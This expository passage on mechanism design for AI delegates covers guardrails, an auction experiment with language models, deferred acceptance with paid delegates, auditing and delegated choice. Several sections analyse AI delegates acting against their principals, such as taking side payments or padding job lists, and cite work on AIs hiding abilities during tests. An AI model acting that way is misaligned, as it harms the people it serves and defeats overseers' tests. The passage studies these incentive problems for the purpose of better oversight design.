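Providers restrict what their delegates may do, for instance with a spending cap. Dube calls such a restriction a guardrail if it only removes messages from the delegate's reach. Let a* be the principal's best message within reach before the guardrail, and suppose there is only one. A guardrail can have these properties:

- **Binding:** an honest report does not produce a*.
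- **Truthful:** the principal gains nothing by lying to the delegate.
- **Capability-preserving:** some report still produces a*.

Dube's second theorem is that no guardrail can at once be binding, keep a* within reach and make honesty optimal. If a* is still within reach, it is still the only best message, because it was the only best one in the larger set. If honesty is also optimal, the honest report must therefore produce a*, so the guardrail is not binding.

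Any two of the properties can hold together. Suppose the highest bidder in an auction pays their own bid, and there is one rival. The rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. For an item worth 200, a bid of b wins with probability b/300 and, if it wins, earns 200 − b, so the best bid is 100, for an expected gain of 33.3. A loyal delegate bids half of whatever value its principal reports. The first two caps below are Dube's.

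| Guardrail | Bid after an honest report | Expected gain | Best lie | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft cap: only 40% of the part above 40 counts | 64 | 29.0 | Claim a value of 380, which restores the bid of 100 | Truthful |
| Hard cap at 40 | 40 | 21.3 | None | Capability-preserving |
| Hard cap at 150 | 100 | 33.3 | None | Binding |

The honest bidder loses 4.3 under the soft cap and could recover all of it by lying. Under the cap at 40, the honest bidder loses 12 and could not recover any of it by lying. A designer can choose whether lying would recover all, part or none of the loss, but any guardrail that pushes honest bidders off their best bid must cause some loss.

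Both caps change the bid after the delegate has chosen it. If the delegate instead chooses the best permitted bid, honesty is always optimal, though the principal still loses out when the best bid overall is not permitted.

In July 2026 Dube ran the auction with 25 language models from five providers, telling each to maximise its client's expected surplus and applying the soft cap to its bids afterwards. Clients of every model could gain by exaggerating. Seventeen models always bid half the reported value, up to the rival's maximum, and their clients did best by overstating the value by a factor of 1.76 on average. With the hard cap at 40, no client gained by lying. Dube then gave five of the models a short menu of bids, and four chose the best one. When Dube explained the soft cap's formula instead, two of the five adjusted well and the other three overcorrected, which left their clients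 worse off than if Dube had not mentioned the cap.

These results show that current models bid sensibly in a simple auction. Given such bidding, the gain from lying follows arithmetically from the cap, which Dube designed to produce it. It is still unknown how much people gain by misdescribing themselves to delegates with real safety rules.

The same trade-off appears in matching. Suppose a provider forbids its delegates from leaving out any partner the principal calls acceptable. Firm f1 can still get w2 by telling its delegate that w1 is unacceptable, so the ban only moves the lie from the delegate to the firm. If the clearinghouse instead requires every firm to rank both workers, f1 gets w1 whichever order it submits, so it has no reason to lie but also cannot get w2. Neither rule affects w1, whose honest list was already her best option.

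Guardrails can also change which equilibria exist. Dube gives an example in which a guardrail harms nobody as long as the others are honest, but removes an equilibrium that was better for everyone. The three-worker market of Fernandez and colleagues is similar, at least for the workers. A ban on leaving out acceptable firms would not hurt any worker whose rivals were honest, but it would remove the equilibrium in which all three workers did better at the firms' expense.

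### What deferred acceptance does to a paid delegate

So far we have asked whether the principal should be honest. We now ask what list a delegate will submit if it has aims of its own.

*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) describes deferred acceptance in a way that makes this easy to answer. When workers propose, the mechanism determines w1's match as follows.

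1. Take w1 out of the market and run deferred acceptance with the firms proposing.
2. Put on w1's menu every firm that would rather have her than the result it got in that run.
3. Give w1 the firm on her menu that her list ranks highest.

Her list isn't used in the first two steps, so it can't change the menu. In the four-participant market without w1, both firms propose to w2, who keeps f2. Firm f1 is unmatched and f2 prefers w1 to w2, so both firms are on w1's menu and she gets f1.

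Now suppose her delegate earns a flat fee if she is matched. She is matched whenever her list contains at least one firm on her menu. The order of the list does not affect whether she is matched, so the delegate gains nothing by changing it. Removing a firm may lower the delegate's chance of earning the fee but cannot raise it.

This removes the bias towards easy matches that a fee per match creates in a decentralised market. In the earlier example, w1 had a 50% chance of a job at f1 worth $20,000 to her and a 75% chance of one at f2 worth $12,000, and a delegate that could try only one preferred f2. Under deferred acceptance, the delegate can list both. If the chances are independent, w1 is matched 87.5% of the time whichever firm is listed first, so a delegate paid $5,000 per match earns $4,375 on average either way. The order still matters to w1, who can expect $14,500 with f1 first and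 $11,500 with f2 first.

The bias returns if the clearinghouse limits the length of lists. If the list can hold only one firm, the delegate lists f2, as it did without a clearinghouse. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof only when proposers can list every firm they would accept.

Even with full lists, the delegate is only indifferent, so a small payment can sway it. In the decentralised example, f1 had to offer a fee above $7,500 to change the delegate's choice. Here one dollar from f2 is enough to make the delegate rank f2 first, because the delegate gives up nothing by doing so. A delegate that earns a percentage of the salary will rank firms by salary for the same reason. Deferred acceptance gives whoever writes the list the best available result by that writer's own standards.

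In the four-participant market, w1 could secure f1 by telling such a delegate that f2 is unacceptable, provided the delegate respects this, because f1 is certain to be on her menu. But with the chances above, she would average $10,000, less than the $11,500 she gets by letting the delegate put f2 first. She therefore has no reason to lie to the delegate, although it is plainly disloyal.

A fee per match also gives the delegate a reason to pad w1's list with jobs she does not want. Suppose she would rather have no job than one at f3, which is on her menu 80% of the time, again independently. If the delegate adds f3 at the bottom of her list, her chance of a match rises from 87.5% to 97.5% and the average fee rises by $500. She still gets f1 or f2 whenever she would have without the addition, but one time in ten she ends up with a job she did not want. Paying the fee only after she has stayed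 in the job for some months would remove most of the reward for padding.

On the firms' side, the same fee leads a delegate to report a firm's preferences truthfully even when a faithful delegate would misreport them. Gonczarowski and colleagues use a theorem that the same participants go unmatched in every stable matching. A firm that truncates its list can at best get a better stable partner, so truncation never turns a vacancy into a hire and may do the reverse. A delegate paid per hire will therefore not truncate f1's list, even if f1 is almost sure that w2 would accept and would gladly take the risk.

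### Comparing the list with the principal's wishes

When workers propose and can submit full lists, no worker gains by departing from her true ranking. An auditor can therefore check w1's delegate using only the ranking she gave it and the list it submitted. Any difference between them is an error, a favour to somebody else or, at best, a harmless omission.

The menu allows a second check. If f2 pays w1's delegate to rank it first, no blocking pair exposes the payment, but both firms are still on her menu. If the clearinghouse sent her the menu after the match, she would see that she could have had f1. She would need to look only at the firms that would have taken her, without having ranked every firm in advance.

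Menus vary greatly in length. With random preferences and 1,000 firms, a worker's menu would hold about seven firms if there were 1,001 workers, which is easy to check, but about 145 if there were 1,000. Publishing menus would also reveal something about how firms ranked workers, which firms may not like.

Firms' delegates are harder to audit because a false list may be good service. Suppose the auditor finds that f1's delegate submitted only w2.

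| Possible explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Good service to f1 | An honest list would have got f1 only w1 |
| A favour to f2 | The same provider serves f2, which gets w1 as a result |
| An error | f1 actually prefers w1 |

The first two explanations can both be true, since the truncation gives both firms their first choice. To test the first, the auditor has to rerun the match with f1's honest list, which requires everyone else's lists. If w2 had refused and f1 had ended up with nobody, the truncation might still have been a sensible risk given what the delegate knew, so the auditor would also need a record of the delegate's estimates at the time. An honest list does not clear the delegate either, because a delegate paid per hire submits an honest list when its principal would prefer a gamble.

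These difficulties are a reason to give the proposing role to the side less able to check its delegates, which in most job markets is the candidates. Their delegates would then be easier to audit than the employers'. But the audit would still rely on what the candidate told the delegate, so it would miss a delegate that asked leading questions or never mentioned a vacancy.

Testers could also look for within-range regret directly by giving a delegate many different reports and checking whether a false one does better than the true one. Dube shows that W is intractable to compute exactly in general but can be estimated from samples. The estimate holds only for the version tested, so a provider has to test again after updating its model, even if it doesn't announce the update. Dube calls it an open problem to certify that a delegate serves its principal.

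### Setting a standard and letting the delegate search

A principal can protect itself without a clearinghouse by limiting what it will accept. In this approach, called delegated choice, the principal announces a set of permitted actions and the better-informed delegate picks one. The economist Bengt Holmström began the study of delegated choice in his 1978 thesis. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) summarises his result that the principal should allow more freedom the more closely the delegate's preferences match its own.

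With an AI delegate, the principal may not know how close that match is. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study an AI whose aims and abilities are both unknown, and which can hide an ability in a test but cannot fake one. In their main example, if more capable models are also less biased, the designer can use tests to set permissions as well as if it knew the model's aims and abilities. If more capable models are instead more biased, testing doesn't help, and the designer's best option is to give every model the same set of permissions.

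In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) ask how much a principal loses by delegating a search. The delegate examines n options, drawn independently from the same distribution, and proposes one. The principal sees only that option but can tell what it is worth to her. If she announces a suitable minimum standard in advance, she can expect at least half of what she would get by choosing from all n options herself. This holds however badly the delegate's interests conflict with hers, and she doesn't need to know what those interests are.

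To see why, suppose there are no ties and the standard θ is set so that the best of the n options has an even chance of meeting it. The best option is never worth more than θ plus the total excess over θ of the options that meet it. The principal gets at least θ half the time. For each option, there is also at least an even chance that none of the others meets the standard. When that happens and the option itself meets the standard, the delegate has to propose it, and the principal gets its excess as well. On average, she therefore gets at least half of θ plus half of the total excess.

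w1 can often do better than half, which is the worst case. Suppose her delegate looks at ten jobs, each equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $20,000 to her. If she searched for herself, she would expect about $18,200. If her delegate's interests were opposed to hers and it had no standard to meet, it would bring her the worst job, worth about $1,800 on average. If she refuses anything below $15,700, at least one job qualifies 91% of the time, and she can expect at least $14,300.

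### When the other side has a delegate too

Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee assumes that only the principal has to approve a proposal, but in a matching market the firm must approve as well. There is a 91% chance that at least one of the ten jobs meets w1's standard, but the chance that one satisfies both sides is only 38% if each firm's delegate applies an equally strict and independent standard to her. If the firms' standards stayed fixed, w1 could restore the guarantee by counting jobs that would refuse her as worth nothing and lowering her standard. But firms can adjust their standards too, and the theorem does not cover two sides that respond to each other.

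The other side's power to refuse can reverse Holmström's advice. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies a proposer who offers several options to someone who can veto them all. The proposer offers a choice in order to avoid a veto, so it offers less choice to someone whose preferences are closer to its own. An employer that lets a candidate choose between contracts is in a similar position.

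Options in a decentralised market also disappear while the delegate is still searching. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) studies a delegate, such as a headhunter, that must propose each option before seeing the next or lose it. In the worst case, the share the principal gets of what she could get by searching alone falls from one half to the order of 1/n, where n is the number of options, because the delegate keeps waiting for an option that is better for itself. This happens only when the options differ enormously in value to the delegate, and the loss is much smaller when those differences are limited.

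One of their examples has two rounds, with one option in each. The first option is worth 8 to the principal a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, and the second is always worth 4. If she chooses for herself, she averages 5. To the delegate, the first option is always worth 3, and the second is worth 16 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the delegate always waits for the second and she gets 4. Her best rule is to refuse the first option when it is worth 1 to her, and the second when it is worth 16 to the delegate, even though the second is always worth 4 to her. The delegate then proposes the first option when it is worth 8 to her, and her average rises to 4.25. An employer could use such a rule only if it knew what each candidate was worth to the headhunter.

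The guarantee also requires the principal to be able to tell what a proposal is worth. According to Hajiaghayi and Shin, if she can't verify this, or in general if checking it is costly, no rule can guarantee her a fixed share of what she could get alone. A job seeker learns much of a job's value only after starting it, and the employer's delegate wrote the description she sees beforehand.

The principal also may not always know what the pool of options looks like, especially when other people's delegates are changing it. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) consider a principal who knows how the delegate's preferences differ from hers but not which situations are likely. If the lowest action the delegate would ever want is at least as high as the highest she would ever want, her safest rule is to ignore its report and always take the action halfway between the lowest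 and highest she would want.

Competition between delegates can help keep them faithful. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe models in which several delegates each propose an option and only the delegate whose proposal wins earns anything. Under some conditions, as the number of delegates grows, the principal's result approaches what she could get on her own. But a job candidate who hired five delegates might also send five times as many applications.
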